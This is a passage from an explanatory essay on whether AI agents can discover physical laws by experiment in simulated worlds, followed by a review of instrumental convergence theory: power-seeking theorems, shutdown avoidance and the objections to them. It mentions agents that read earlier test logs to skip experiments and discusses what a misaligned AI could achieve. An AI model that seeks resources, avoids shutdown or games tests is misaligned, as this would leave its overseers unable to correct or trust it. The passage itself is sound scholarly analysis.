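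The individual cases only partly fit the obvious explanation, that the model remembered the history and could not judge the theories. It always got the relativity case right, even without names, perhaps because it recognised the story anyway. Names also raised its score from 25% to 83% on two cases constructed for the test, which presumably had no history for it to remember. Meaningful words may simply give useful hints. With only five cases and one fairly small model, the experiment is mainly a warning against treating a correct answer about a famous discovery as evidence of insight.

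A cleaner approach is to keep the discovery out of the training text. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed testing whether a model whose knowledge stops in 1911 could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the model is given the observations made before relativity, along with consistency requirements, and has to invent the principles itself.

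A broader proposal, the Einstein test, would have experts choose a historical breakthrough without telling the developers in advance. The system could also ask for measurements, and the experts would supply any that scientists of the period could have made, running the experiment if necessary. This is a sensible way to test a scientist but a less direct test of what passive data can teach, because a system that passed might owe its success to the measurements it asked for.

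Michael Hla has tried something like Hassabis's test on a small scale. He trained GPT-1900, a model with 3.29 billion parameters, on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900, and then on physics texts of the period. He then gave it observations that the physics of 1900 could not explain and rewarded it for good reasoning about them. His description of one stage, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, lists the photoelectric effect (light knocking electrons out of metal), the glow of hot bodies and radioactive decay. The model had to explain why its old physics failed, which is easier than finding the replacement. Physicists had also reported all three phenomena before 1900, so the model may have read about them.

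That version has a physics score of 0.58, and Hla calls a later one, v11, the best performer. It is hard to conclude much from the 0.58, because he took the model from the training step where its score peaked, which tends to inflate the result. The score also combines coherence, spotting the contradiction and any new suggestion into a single number.

Later knowledge could have leaked into the experiment in several ways. The first is through the text, since an old book may have a modern preface or a wrong date in the catalogue. According to Hla's page for a stricter version, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the 22 billion tokens used to train the standard model include some data from after 1900. The version that scored 0.58 appears to be based on that standard model. For the stricter version, Hla started again with only older text and filtered the physics books for anachronisms.

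Filtering the books cannot remove the experimenters' hindsight. In 1900 nobody knew which of many puzzling results would overturn physics, but Hla's model received a short list of those that did. The rewards could also leak modern physics, because whoever or whatever grades the answers has learned it. If the grades favour answers that sound like Planck or Einstein, hundreds of rounds of training will push the model towards such answers.

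Developers can at least check whether later text has leaked into the training data. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, present a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on text written before 1931. They measured the probability it assigned to descriptions of historical events from different periods. Such a model should on average assign lower probabilities to events after its cutoff than to earlier ones, so a later event with an unexpectedly high probability deserves a closer look. Talkie's cutoff falls after the development of relativity but before the discovery of the neutron and nuclear fission.

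### Whether language models can form new hypotheses

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks such tests will fail and that more text won't fix the problem. He uses the philosopher Charles Peirce's distinction between deduction, induction and abduction. Deduction applies a rule to a case. If warm milk spoils and this milk got warm, it will spoil. Induction infers the rule from many cartons. Abduction guesses at a cause or a new rule to explain a surprising result, as when someone finds one sour carton and suspects the fridge's door seal. Zahavy grants that language models are good at induction and increasingly good at deduction, but argues that they are structurally incapable of the abduction that new theories require.

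General relativity is his main example. Before 1915, Newton's theory fitted almost every measurement, and astronomers could attribute the anomaly in Mercury's orbit to an unseen planet, Vulcan. A system that learned by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce. Deduction couldn't have supplied the new principles either, because it has to start from principles.

Zahavy thinks Einstein found the principles of general relativity by imagining physical sensations. In one thought experiment, a physicist stands in a closed box that accelerates through empty space. Dropped objects all seem to fall at the same rate, as they do on Earth, and Einstein concluded that acceleration and gravity are locally the same thing. A language model has never felt its own weight, so on Zahavy's account it could not make this step, though he thinks a model given the principles could plausibly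 derive the equations. As a remedy, he suggests simulated worlds in which a system can act, like those of DeepMind's Genie.

The point about scarce data is partly right, but measurements mattered more than Zahavy allows. The record of Mercury's orbit helped Einstein reject his 1913 draft, as Zahavy reports. The thought experiment also depended on measurements, because it works only if gravity makes everything fall at the same rate, which the physicist Loránd Eötvös had confirmed to about one part in a billion.

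The appeal to sensation is weaker, because the box is easy to analyse on paper. If the floor accelerates upwards at a rate *a* and nothing touches the objects, the gap between each object and the floor shrinks by ½ · *a* · *t*². In a uniform gravitational field of strength *g*, the gap shrinks by ½ · *g* · *t*². Neither result depends on the object's mass. A system that knew only text could derive both formulas and notice that they match, but it would then have to treat the match as a law of nature instead of a coincidence. Remembering the feeling of a lift may have helped Einstein do this, but Zahavy gives no strong reason to think it was the only way.

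Zahavy also cites ARC as a test of abduction. In each ARC puzzle, the solver infers a hidden rule from two to five pairs of coloured grids. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 76% on the first version of ARC in December 2024, far above earlier language models' scores. Developers have had plenty of time to train on similar puzzles, and Zahavy says that ARC does not test the invention of the imagined scene. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that language models are incapable of abduction in general.

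Shalyt and colleagues agree with Zahavy that AI systems have not produced a theory like Einstein's, but they explain it differently. They sort discoveries into new solutions, new equations and new mathematical frameworks, and find no AI discovery that qualifies as a new framework. They doubt that AI lacks creativity, citing an OpenAI model's disproof of a well-known geometrical conjecture by Paul Erdős. In a large enough space of ideas, they argue, new ones are easy to find, and the rare skill is judging which are worth years of work. Scientists seldom write down how they make that judgement, so the training text contains few examples of it. This explanation seems more plausible than a structural barrier. However, the Erdős example does not refute Zahavy, since he limits his proposal to the physical sciences.

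Hassabis's 1911 cutoff is too late to settle their disagreement. Einstein published the idea behind the box in 1907, so a model with text up to 1911 could have been trained on the step that Zahavy considers out of reach. A fair test of Zahavy's claim needs a cutoff before that publication. Hla's *GPT-1905* has a suitable cutoff and was trained on about 40 billion tokens, but the model is so small that its failure would be weak evidence for the claim.

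For most goals, a misaligned AI could read the physics known in 2026 and would not need a new framework. Shalyt and colleagues note that a model can be extremely useful even if it is wrong about the underlying mechanism. They compare today's predictive systems with ancient optics, which described refraction quite well using a false theory of vision.

### What text conveys about the senses

Zahavy's argument also raises the question of how much a model can learn about touch, taste and movement from descriptions. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings by people and by language models for about 4,400 words. The models' ratings were close to people's on features such as whether a word is pleasant or emotionally arousing, less close on how strongly people experience a thing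 through particular senses, and least close on which parts of the body people use with it. Models that had also trained on images were closer to people on visual features.

Text thus seems to be a poor source for some aspects of bodily experience, perhaps because people rarely write down what every reader already knows. But a model that matches human ratings poorly could still learn physical facts. The system at the dairy's cold store doesn't need to learn what four degrees feels like to learn that milk keeps at that temperature. The gap would matter more if the system had to talk an employee through replacing a door seal by touch.

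### From small models to capable ones

The orbit model started with no knowledge of physics and could not run programs or write equations. A leading language model can already state Newton's law and could run the same formula search that Vafa and colleagues used, so their experiment gives little reason to think it would fail to work out gravity from orbits. Similarly, GPT-1900 was trained on a tiny fraction of the text used to train a modern model, and the supply of old books limits how much its training set can grow.

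We learn more from these experiments about how to judge large models than about what large models can do. A model can predict almost perfectly without having learned the underlying law, so accurate predictions alone don't prove that a model of any size has a world model. A better test changes the task, as the inductive bias probe does. Large models are also harder to test because their training data contains the answers. Shalyt and colleagues suggest using artificial worlds with hidden, invented laws, which the models could not have learned from existing text.

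In the orbit experiment, no learner, however intelligent, could work out the mass of a single light planet orbiting a heavy sun from the record of its positions, because a planet's mass cancels out of the equation for its own path. Astronomers find the masses of real planets by watching their moons or the spacecraft that fly past them. The simulated planets had no moons, so a learner that needed a planet's mass would have had to send something there.

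## Controlled experiments: AI agents that choose their own experiments

The model in the orbit experiment could only watch its planets. Other researchers have let AI agents act on a simulated world. For example, an agent can measure how strongly a body pulls by releasing an object next to it and watching how the object moves. In most of these studies, the researchers write a simulation whose laws differ from those of the real world and hide the laws from the agent. The agent runs a limited number of experiments and then has to state the laws. It can't recall them from its training, and the laws in a textbook will usually be wrong for the simulation.

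NewtonBench, one of the earlier tests of this kind, has 324 tasks. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) divides them among 12 areas of physics, each with three versions of an altered law, three levels of equation difficulty and three levels of complexity for the surrounding system (12 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 324). According to *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), the designers altered well-known laws while keeping the units consistent. The agent chooses experiments and has to recover the exact equation. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) notes that the agent already knows which variables matter. That removes a hard part of many real discoveries, since someone who knows that a force depends on two masses and a distance only has to find the formula.

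### Worlds with unfamiliar forces

Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) built 22 small worlds of moving particles for *DiscoverPhysics*. In one world the force fades exponentially with distance, in another it alternates between attraction and repulsion, and in a third invisible particles pull on the visible ones. The agent learns what it can control but gets no hint about the force or anything hidden.

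In each round, the agent submits a list of test particles. It usually chooses where each one starts, how fast it moves, how strongly it responds to the force, and when to measure it. The simulator runs the particles under the hidden law and returns their positions and velocities, with small random errors in the positions. The agent can also propose a law and have a program fit the law's constants to the data so far. After at most 16 rounds, it must submit an explanation in words and a computer program that predicts how particles move.

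To pass a world, the agent has to do well on both. The program predicts the paths of new particles, and its error must satisfy

mean squared error / variance of the true positions < 0.1.

A program that always predicted the average position would score about 1. The explanation must also score at least 0.9 out of 1 when another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, grades it against a human-written marking scheme. An agent that predicted well as Kepler did, without finding the law, would therefore fail.

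Wiemann and colleagues tested 11 models, five times in each world.

| Model | Worlds passed in one attempt (average) | Worlds passed at least once in five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26.4% | 50.0% (11 of 22) |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.7% | 36.4% (8) |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 4.5% | 9.1% (2) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2.6% | 9.1% (2) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 9.1% (2) |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.0% | 4.5% (1) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.9% | 4.5% (1) |
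| Four other models | 0% | 0% |

The abstract's claim that the strongest agents pass half of the worlds is true only of Claude Opus 4.7, and only when it gets five attempts. If all the worlds had been equally hard for it, five attempts would have been enough in

1 − (1 − 0.264)⁵ = 78%

of them. It passed only 50%, so further attempts helped in some worlds and were useless in others. The hardest worlds were mostly those with hidden structure, such as invisible particles or an extra dimension. On the other hand, GPT-5.5 passed eight worlds where its predecessor GPT-5.4 had passed one, and both leading models ran at default settings, with less reasoning than they can do. Newer models would probably do better.

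The judge may have been too strict in places, since a law can fail such a test and still be good enough to act on. In one published run, an agent's program used an inverse-square force and predicted the new paths almost perfectly, but the judge gave the agent's explanation 5 out of 10 because it did not name the mathematical operator in the marking scheme.

### Chosen experiments and random ones

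An agent might succeed because it chooses good experiments or because it interprets results well. To tell these apart, Wiemann and colleagues repeated the test with random starting positions, while the agent still saw the results and proposed laws. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both did worse than when they chose the positions themselves. The open-source models, which were weaker but had the same access to the world, did about as well with random positions as with their own.

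The two leading models also used additional rounds differently. Claude Opus 4.7 improved each time the limit rose, from two rounds to four, eight and sixteen. GPT-5.5 was ahead at the three lower limits. Its predictions kept getting more accurate with more rounds, but its pass rate and explanations hardly improved after four. Wiemann and colleagues think GPT-5.5 tends to settle on a law early and then adjust its constants.

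Two runs by Claude Opus 4.7 in the same world illustrate how much the choice of experiment can matter. A fixed particle alternately attracts and repels a moving one, with a force proportional to

cos(π*t*/2) / *r*,

where *r* is the distance and *t* is the time since the start. In the successful run, the agent noticed that velocities were rising and falling, measured over much longer times, and found the law in four rounds. In the other run, it saw that the first movements fitted a steady force proportional to 1/*r*, and it went on to measure at shorter and shorter times. After a tenth of a time unit the force has weakened by only about 1%, so a steady force and an alternating one predict nearly the same result. Every new measurement agreed with the wrong law without counting against the right one. The agent submitted the wrong law after five of its 16 rounds.

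Even a well-chosen experiment is of little use if the agent never considers the right explanation. In the world with invisible particles, neither leading model suggested in any run that such particles existed. Claude Opus 4.7 once measured an acceleration 6.7 times as large as the visible particles could account for, and attributed this to noise and chaotic motion, whereas Le Verrier inferred Neptune from a far smaller discrepancy. Causal theory shows that few experiments can be enough, but only for an experimenter who already has a list of the variables.

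Wiemann and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to insufficient experimentation, but their own breakdown of 50 failed runs only partly supports this. In 15 runs, the main problem was that the agent did not consider the right kind of law. In nine it chose its experiments poorly, and in three it stopped at the wrong time. Another 15 runs failed because of faulty code or numerical methods, which more experiments would not have fixed. The breakdown is uncertain because Claude Opus 4.7 assigned a single main cause to each run, and some of the runs were its own.

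### Results outside physics

The British research funding agency ARIA has run similar tests in several sciences. ARIA's *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026) introduces Albert, a system that Ant Rowstron and Aayush Chadha built to find out whether AI models can discover rules unlike anything in their training data. Albert divides the work among several agents. One proposes hypotheses and possible experiments, another decides which to pursue, and a third runs the chosen experiment with simulated instruments.

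ARIA put Albert into five invented worlds with about five rules each and gave it up to 24 hours per run. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) reports that Albert's success varied a great deal between fields. In chemistry, Albert found all five rules when it ran on GPT-5.5 but only two on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. In a world of causal relationships, it found every rule on Gemini and missed one on GPT-5.5. It found at most three of the five rules in each of ecology, genetics and physics on either model, and those worlds included rules that none of the models ARIA tested found.

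These scores are generous. ARIA ran each model three times per world, counted only the best run and took nothing off for wrong rules, so a model that found all the rules in one run and none in the other two would get full marks. ARIA keeps the details of the worlds secret so that they don't end up in training data. This is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from judging how hard the rules were.

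In early runs, some agents read the logs of previous attempts instead of repeating the experiments. ARIA had to block this because it spoiled the test. Outside a test, reading old logs is a good way to run fewer experiments.

### Exploring without a task

The agents in these studies knew that there were laws to discover. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that didn't know this. Their test, LongChang, places an agent in a simulated room with balls and boxes and tells it to explore freely and report what it learns. Fourteen of the fifteen scenes each have one altered law, such as heavier objects falling more slowly, and the other follows ordinary physics. The agent has up to 100 turns to push, throw, hold and release objects, and it can design apparatus, such as a pendulum, which then works inside the simulation.

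A single well-chosen test can separate two explanations of the same scene. In one scene, a red ball and a blue ball collide, and each takes on the other's colour. After a second collision, they have their original colours back. The balls may exchange colours when they touch, or each may flip independently between red and blue whenever something hits it.

| Collision | If balls exchange colours | If each ball flips |
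|---|---|---|
| Red ball hits blue ball | Blue and red | Blue and red |
| The same balls collide again | Red and blue | Red and blue |
| Red ball hits red ball | Both stay red | Both turn blue |

More collisions between a red and a blue ball would not show whether the balls exchanged colours or each flipped independently, so OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra collided two red balls. Both stayed red, so this one test ruled out independent flipping. They would also have stayed red if balls flip only when their colours differ. The agent would need a ball of a third colour to distinguish that rule from an exchange.

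A run counted as a discovery only if the model's report stated the whole law, including when it applies, and the recorded experiments supported every claim in the report. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged whether runs met both criteria. GPT-6 Astra made a discovery in 16.7% of its runs, and none of the other 11 models made any. Yang and colleagues then changed the conditions for GPT-6 Astra.

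| Condition | Discovery rate | Probable number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Free exploration, 100 turns | 16.7% | 7 of 42 |
| With a stated task and a clue | 28.6% | 12 of 42 |
| Without the ability to build apparatus | 4.8% | 2 of 42 |
| With a limit of 500 turns | 14.3% | 6 of 42 |

They report only percentages for these conditions, but all four are consistent with 42 runs, three in each of the 14 altered scenes. The false-alarm rate is also consistent with three runs per scene. In the ordinary scene, the judge rejected 36.1% of reports for claiming an altered law or giving an unsupported explanation. Twelve models with three runs each would produce 36 reports, and 13 of 36 is 36.1%.

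If guidance made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one between seven and 12 successes would occur about 30% of the time, assuming the runs are independent. For seven and two successes, the figure is about 16%. A clue and a workshop quite plausibly help, but the numbers in this experiment are too small to establish that. The difference between seven successes and none is harder to attribute to chance.

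However, that contrast depends heavily on the judge. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 stated the correct law in seven of 42 runs (16.7%), one fewer than GPT-6 Astra. But the judge found that none of its 42 reports had enough support for every claim, whereas it accepted the evidence in 41 of GPT-6 Astra's. This may be partly because Claude Opus 5 explored for more than twice as many turns, and a longer report with more claims has more chances to include one that fails. No human checked the verdicts, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the experiments and how much from the way the agents wrote them up.

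When GPT-6 Astra failed, it was usually because it stopped with only part of the answer. For instance, it found that two red balls attract each other but didn't test how the attraction changes with distance or whether other red balls attract too. Raising the limit to 500 turns didn't change this, because the model already had more access to the world than it used. It took only about 40 turns under either limit.

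Agents also differed in how they responded to surprises. In one scene, a force pushes the red ball north but stops for ten seconds after any push or throw. When the red ball began to move while GPT-6 Astra was holding the blue one, the agent postponed its planned test, measured the delay, and checked whether pushing the blue ball would reset the delay. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart and carried on with its plan. A misaligned AI with a goal would have its own questions, so in that respect the guided runs may be the better comparison, although nobody would give it the clue that those agents received.

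### When measurements cost something

Real measurements take money and time, and better ones usually take more of both. *MAD Physics* (Jain, Bennani and colleagues, 2026) built this trade-off into a test of four Gemini models. In two of its three types of world, the agent can only observe, as an astronomer does, choosing what to measure, when and how precisely.

| Precision | Typical error | Cost | Measurements that a budget of 200 buys |
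|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1 | 2 | 100 |
| Medium | 0.01 | 5 | 40 |
| High | 0.001 | 10 | 20 |

Suppose that an agent wants to know exactly where a motionless object is. If it spends its whole budget on low-precision measurements and averages them, the error shrinks to

0.1 / √100 = 0.01,

which a single medium-precision measurement achieves for a fortieth of the price. Cheap measurements are better when the agent needs rough positions for many objects at many times. A good experimenter would probably use both, with cheap measurements to get an overview and expensive ones to decide between the remaining explanations.

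The models used their budgets poorly. In one world, several bodies attract each other inside a box, and the agent must predict their positions at a later time. Gemini 3 Flash did best under ordinary physics, with an average error of 0.29 times the diagonal of the box. An agent that took no measurements and always named the centre would have done about as well. If the bodies are equally likely to be anywhere in a square box of side *L*, the typical error of that guess is

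(*L*/√6) / (*L*√2) ≈ 0.29.

This doesn't prove that the model had misunderstood gravity, because bodies that attract one another and bounce off walls probably move chaotically, so nobody could predict them for long. The agents' attempts to write down the altered laws are better evidence of what they understood. They found the right formula in only one case, a gravity that weakens in proportion to distance instead of distance squared.

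Jain and colleagues also tried telling the agents to list rival hypotheses and pick the measurement that would reduce uncertainty most for its cost. This strategy reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's error in all six versions of the gravity test, although the results were still poor. It slightly increased the error of the stronger Gemini 3 Flash in four of the six. Each result averages only three starting arrangements, so the small differences may be noise.

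Prior knowledge sometimes hurt performance. In a simpler version, the agent knew the form of the altered law and had to estimate one number, measuring how far it departed from ordinary physics. Gemini 2.5 Pro consistently underestimated this number. That bias would rarely be a problem in the real world, where ordinary physics is correct.

An agent can sometimes compensate for imprecise instruments through its choice of experiments. Wiemann and colleagues increased the random errors in two of their worlds. In the one with 26 particles, Claude Opus 4.7 still explained the law well at ten times the usual noise, because it recognised the problem and planned experiments to reduce its effect, such as repeated runs that it could average. In a world with only two particles, the explanations became much worse once the noise passed four times the usual level. Wiemann and colleagues report that even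 minimal noise halved the success of agents in NewtonBench.

ARIA's alloy test puts a price on the number of experiments. Albert mixes 40 base compounds that interact in unexpected ways, looking for the best material. Even if each compound could only be in or out of the mixture, there would be

2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 trillion

mixtures, so Albert can't try them all. The best material is worth 100 points, and every experiment costs some. Another experiment is worth running only as long as the expected improvement is greater than its cost, so the agent has to judge when to stop as well as what to try.

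ARIA compared four versions of Albert, running each version 50 times with each model. In the simplest version, the model operated the instruments directly. In the other three, it could write programs, keep notes on good strategies from earlier runs, or both. ARIA found surprisingly little benefit from these additions. Writing a program sometimes gave Albert a useful search method, but sometimes led to hours of debugging. At least for models of that generation, more computation could not reliably substitute for choosing experiments well.

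### Trying things out on the case at hand

An AI system in the real world would seldom need to discover a new law of physics. More often, it would need to apply laws it already knows to a particular arrangement of objects. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability with simulated mechanical puzzles. In one type, the agent has to drop a red ball onto a catapult so that a green ball flies to a target. The agent gets a full description of the scene, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved none of these puzzles by reasoning alone.

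A small change in the drop can greatly affect where the ball lands. In one puzzle the target was at position 3.5. With the first drop, the green ball landed at 4.78, too far to the right. The agent raised the drop by half a unit to shorten the throw, and the ball landed at −0.92, behind the catapult. The agent then tried the height halfway between, and the ball landed at 3.29, which solved the puzzle. The agent knew enough mechanics to choose what to vary, but it needed trials to find out by how much.

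Even when Claude Sonnet 4.6 could run trials on each puzzle, it solved only 11% of the catapult puzzles and 20% of another hard type. Chandra and colleagues then let a model write notes on what had worked in earlier puzzles. With these notes and no trials, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 19% of new puzzles of the two types, or 45% when it reasoned for longer. With the notes and full use of the simulator, it solved 91%. GPT-6 Astra solved 6% of the catapult puzzles and 0% of the other type without notes or trials, and 100% and 76% with both.

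The type of feedback mattered less than one might expect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still solved 90% of the puzzles when it had its notes and learned only whether each attempt had succeeded. That feedback is one bit per attempt, which even a very limited connection to the world could carry. The cold-store system could get as much information from an employee who answered "better" or "worse" after each change to the thermostat. In the real store, though, each answer would take hours, and a failed attempt might spoil the milk.

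The method also improved explanations in two of the DiscoverPhysics worlds. Claude Sonnet 5's average score rose from 0.52 to 0.85 in the world with the alternating force and from 0.58 to 0.92 in the other. This result is harder to interpret because the notes came from earlier runs in the same worlds and may have contained part of the answer.

### From simulated worlds to real ones

Simulated experiments are quick and cost almost nothing. If each of the 16 rounds in DiscoverPhysics took 20 hours, like the reactions in GPT-5's protein laboratory, an agent would need almost two weeks to finish one world. An agent in a simulation can also restart from exactly the same state, which is impossible with a patient or a storm and difficult even with a bottle of milk. In LongChang, 48% of GPT-6 Astra's attempts to build apparatus failed, but each failure used up only a turn and no materials.

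The simulated worlds are also simpler than real ones. The DiscoverPhysics worlds have at most about 35 particles, and their instruments make only random errors, whereas real instruments also drift or consistently read too high. The researchers wrote each law, usually in a line or two, so the agent could count on a short answer. No single short law covers the temperature in a cold store, which depends on the door, the seals, the compressor, the deliveries and the staff's habits.

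In other ways, the real world is easier than these tests. The researchers deliberately made textbooks useless, but most of what a model has read about refrigeration is true in a real cold store. An AI there could also ask the staff, who may already know that the door sticks. The tests are therefore most informative about cases where neither books nor people have the answer. In those cases, the leading agents of 2026 could often find a simple law in a few rounds, but they were much less reliable when the law involved something they couldn't see.

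## Theory: when a goal gives reason to acquire resources

The AI system at the dairy's cold store aims to keep the number of spoilage reports low, and a second compressor would help it do so. The compressor would also help a system whose goal was to keep the milk fresh, or one whose goal was to freeze the entire stock. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that sufficiently advanced AI systems of almost any design would have reasons to acquire resources, keep themselves running and protect their goals from change. He called these tendencies the "basic AI drives". In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom refined the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals and would probably pursue them.

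### The argument in steps

For resources, the argument runs as follows:

1. The agent has a goal and chooses whatever it expects to serve that goal best.
2. Extra resources add to what the agent can do and take nothing away, because it can leave them unused.
3. For many different goals, something that the extra resources make possible would serve the goal better than anything the agent could do before.
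4. So agents with many different goals would be better off with more resources.
5. Getting the resources would cost these agents less, measured by their own goals, than the resources are worth to them.
6. So agents with many different goals will try to get more resources.

Step 4 follows from the first three, but step 6 also needs step 5, because something useful may still not be worth pursuing. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow says he doesn't try to become a billionaire because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. He also imagines an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to gather resources or invent new technology would delay the milk.

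Step 3 is vague about what it means to serve a goal. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that the whole argument needs an account of this and examines two candidates, one based on probability and one on fit. The formal versions avoid the problem by assigning each outcome a numerical value to the agent and assuming that the agent maximises the total or average.

### A choice between one outcome and three

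Suppose that an agent has two choices. The first leads to outcome A, and the second lets the agent pick B, C or D. An observer who knows nothing about the agent's goal could represent this ignorance by drawing the four values independently from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome then has one chance in four of being the best, and the agent makes the second choice unless the best is A:

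P(second choice is best) = ¼ + ¼ + ¼ = ¾.

If the second choice keeps *n* outcomes available, the probability is *n*/(*n* + 1), which approaches 1 as *n* grows. The observer can predict well without knowing what the agent wants.

Suppose the observer learns that the agent values A at 1 and everything else at 0. The agent makes the first choice every time, and would do so even if the second choice led to a million outcomes. The figure of three in four came entirely from the observer not knowing the goal.

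Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a much more general version of the first result. Their agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. A reward that arrives one step later counts for less by a factor γ, which is below 1. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state, and the agent follows an optimal policy, one that collects the largest possible total. They define the power of a state *s* as

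POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)],

where *R*(*s*) is the reward in *s* itself, *V*(*s*) is the largest total the agent can collect from *s* onwards, and the average covers all the goals the agent might have. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out a reward that the agent gets whatever it does next. The factor in front turns a total over all future steps into an average per step.

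In one of their examples, the agent can shut down for good or enter a room with two states, where it can stay in either or move between them. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of ½, the average of a single draw. The room has a power of ⅔, the average of the higher of two draws.

Their main results are about "most" goals, in a special sense of the word. Any goal yields a set of goals when its rewards are reassigned among the states in every possible way. Suppose that the options after one action include a relabelled copy of the options after another, and that no third action leads to either set of states. Then at least as many of the reassigned goals favour the action with more options as favour the other. In the example with four outcomes, the rewards of a goal that values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 can be assigned in four ways,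 three of which favour the second choice. Models of this kind often represent shutdown as a single state with no way out, so most goals favour avoiding it.

The theorems are about options, and they don't prove that agents would seek resources. Turner and colleagues conjectured that agents that care about the distant future almost as much as the present would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

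### More options are not always more resources

Gallow also finds that an agent with random goals would favour choices that allow more choices later, but he denies that this amounts to a tendency to gather resources or even to stay alive. In one of his examples, an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. If the game has at most three rounds, the agent has four plans: take the safe option at once, play once and then stop, play twice and then stop, or play all three times. Three of the four begin by pulling the trigger, so an agent that was equally likely to favour any plan would probably start by risking its life.

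The result also doesn't show that an agent would want to remove people. Other agents keep presenting it with new decisions, so a world without people might offer it fewer choices. An option can also be more likely than each alternative and still be unlikely. If one of 1,000 options is twice as probable as each of the others, the agent chooses it only about 0.2% of the time.

Gallow found two other biases. Under slightly stronger assumptions, agents with random goals favour actions with predictable results. In many simple cases they also prefer to keep their current goals, as Omohundro and Bostrom expected. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, however, argues that instrumental rationality does not require this. Neither bias clearly favours gathering resources. The results of a new technology, for example, are often hard to predict.

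These arguments count against a blanket claim about resources, but they don't affect ordinary cases. Russian roulette offers more choices only to a player who survives, whereas money usually gives an agent more choices without that risk. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether a real AI system's decisions are more like Russian roulette or more like finding a banknote in the street. Gallow assigns no probabilities to the decisions an agent might face, and he thinks we can learn what goals future systems are likely to have only through empirical work.

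### Goals that come from training

Developers train an AI system towards something, so even a misaligned goal is not drawn at random and usually has some connection with what the training rewarded. For example, the cold-store system's goal of few spoilage reports is a distorted version of keeping milk fit to drink.

The philosopher David Thorstad makes this objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He imagines someone who would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values this person places on the two acts would produce a robber, but it doesn't follow that the person could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible actions creates many more reassigned goals that favour crime, without making this person any more dangerous. Anyone who predicts a trained system's behaviour from the claim that most reassigned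 goals favour keeping options open would have to show that training could easily have produced those other goals.

Thorstad's second objection concerns how a modeller counts outcomes. Suppose that outcome A in the earlier example is shutdown. An engineer replaces it with nine idle states, in each of which the agent counts a different breed of sheep, and lets the agent choose among them. There are now 12 outcomes. If their values are independent draws, the first choice is best in

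9/12 = ¾

of cases, so the result has reversed. Thorstad, who calls a larger version of this Dreamland, presents it as a dilemma. If the reversal is real, engineers could remove the danger by offering their systems enough harmless ways to be idle. If it isn't, because any sensible agent would see that one breed of sheep is as good as another, then the number of outcomes was never a reliable guide to what an agent would do.

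The second answer is surely right. A defender of the theorems can reply that resources make possible outcomes such as a bridge, a vaccine or a telescope, and that the differences between these matter for many goals, whereas the differences between idle states matter for hardly any. That is plausible, but it is a claim about which goals agents are likely to have, and the counting was supposed to make such claims unnecessary.

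Another option is to count only some possible goals. *Instrumental convergence*, a page on the forum mirror GreaterWrong, refers to most goals that have a compact description, which excludes those that amount to a long list of arbitrary preferences. However, "stay switched off" is also very compact, so the result still depends on which short goals training tends to produce.

Training could also make an AI more likely to value resources than if its goals were drawn at random. Thorstad mentions an agent that was rewarded in training for opening chests with keys. Because every chest needed a key, the agent came to pursue keys for their own sake, and when keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Money and computing power help with many of the tasks on which developers train AI systems, so training could similarly produce a system that values them directly. Thorstad replies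 that such examples come from very simple systems, and that a modern language model could explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. But a model could explain the mistake and still make it, and only tests of its behaviour can show whether it does.

Turner and colleagues knew that their theorems covered only optimal policies and expected later work to deal with learned ones. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) devotes a chapter to learned policies.

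### Regions the agent does not care about

A different theorem avoids the problem of random goals, because it applies to an agent with one fixed goal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, imagine a universe that consists of separate regions. In each region the agent can act, use resources and sometimes gain new ones. The value of a whole history is the sum of the values of the regions in their final states:

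*U* = *U*₁ + *U*₂ + … + *U*ₙ.

The agent is indifferent to a region if that region's term is the same whatever happens there. A person might be indifferent to a disused quarry, and would enter it only to fetch something they could use elsewhere.

The theorem relies on what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a cheap lunch, a series of actions that may tie up some resources for a while but gives them all back and produces something extra. Solar panels are their example, since it takes energy to build a panel but the panel eventually repays it. Suppose that

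- the agent is indifferent to a region,
- a cheap lunch is available there that needs only resources the agent isn't using elsewhere, and
- the proceeds would pay for a plan in the other regions that is better than any plan without them.

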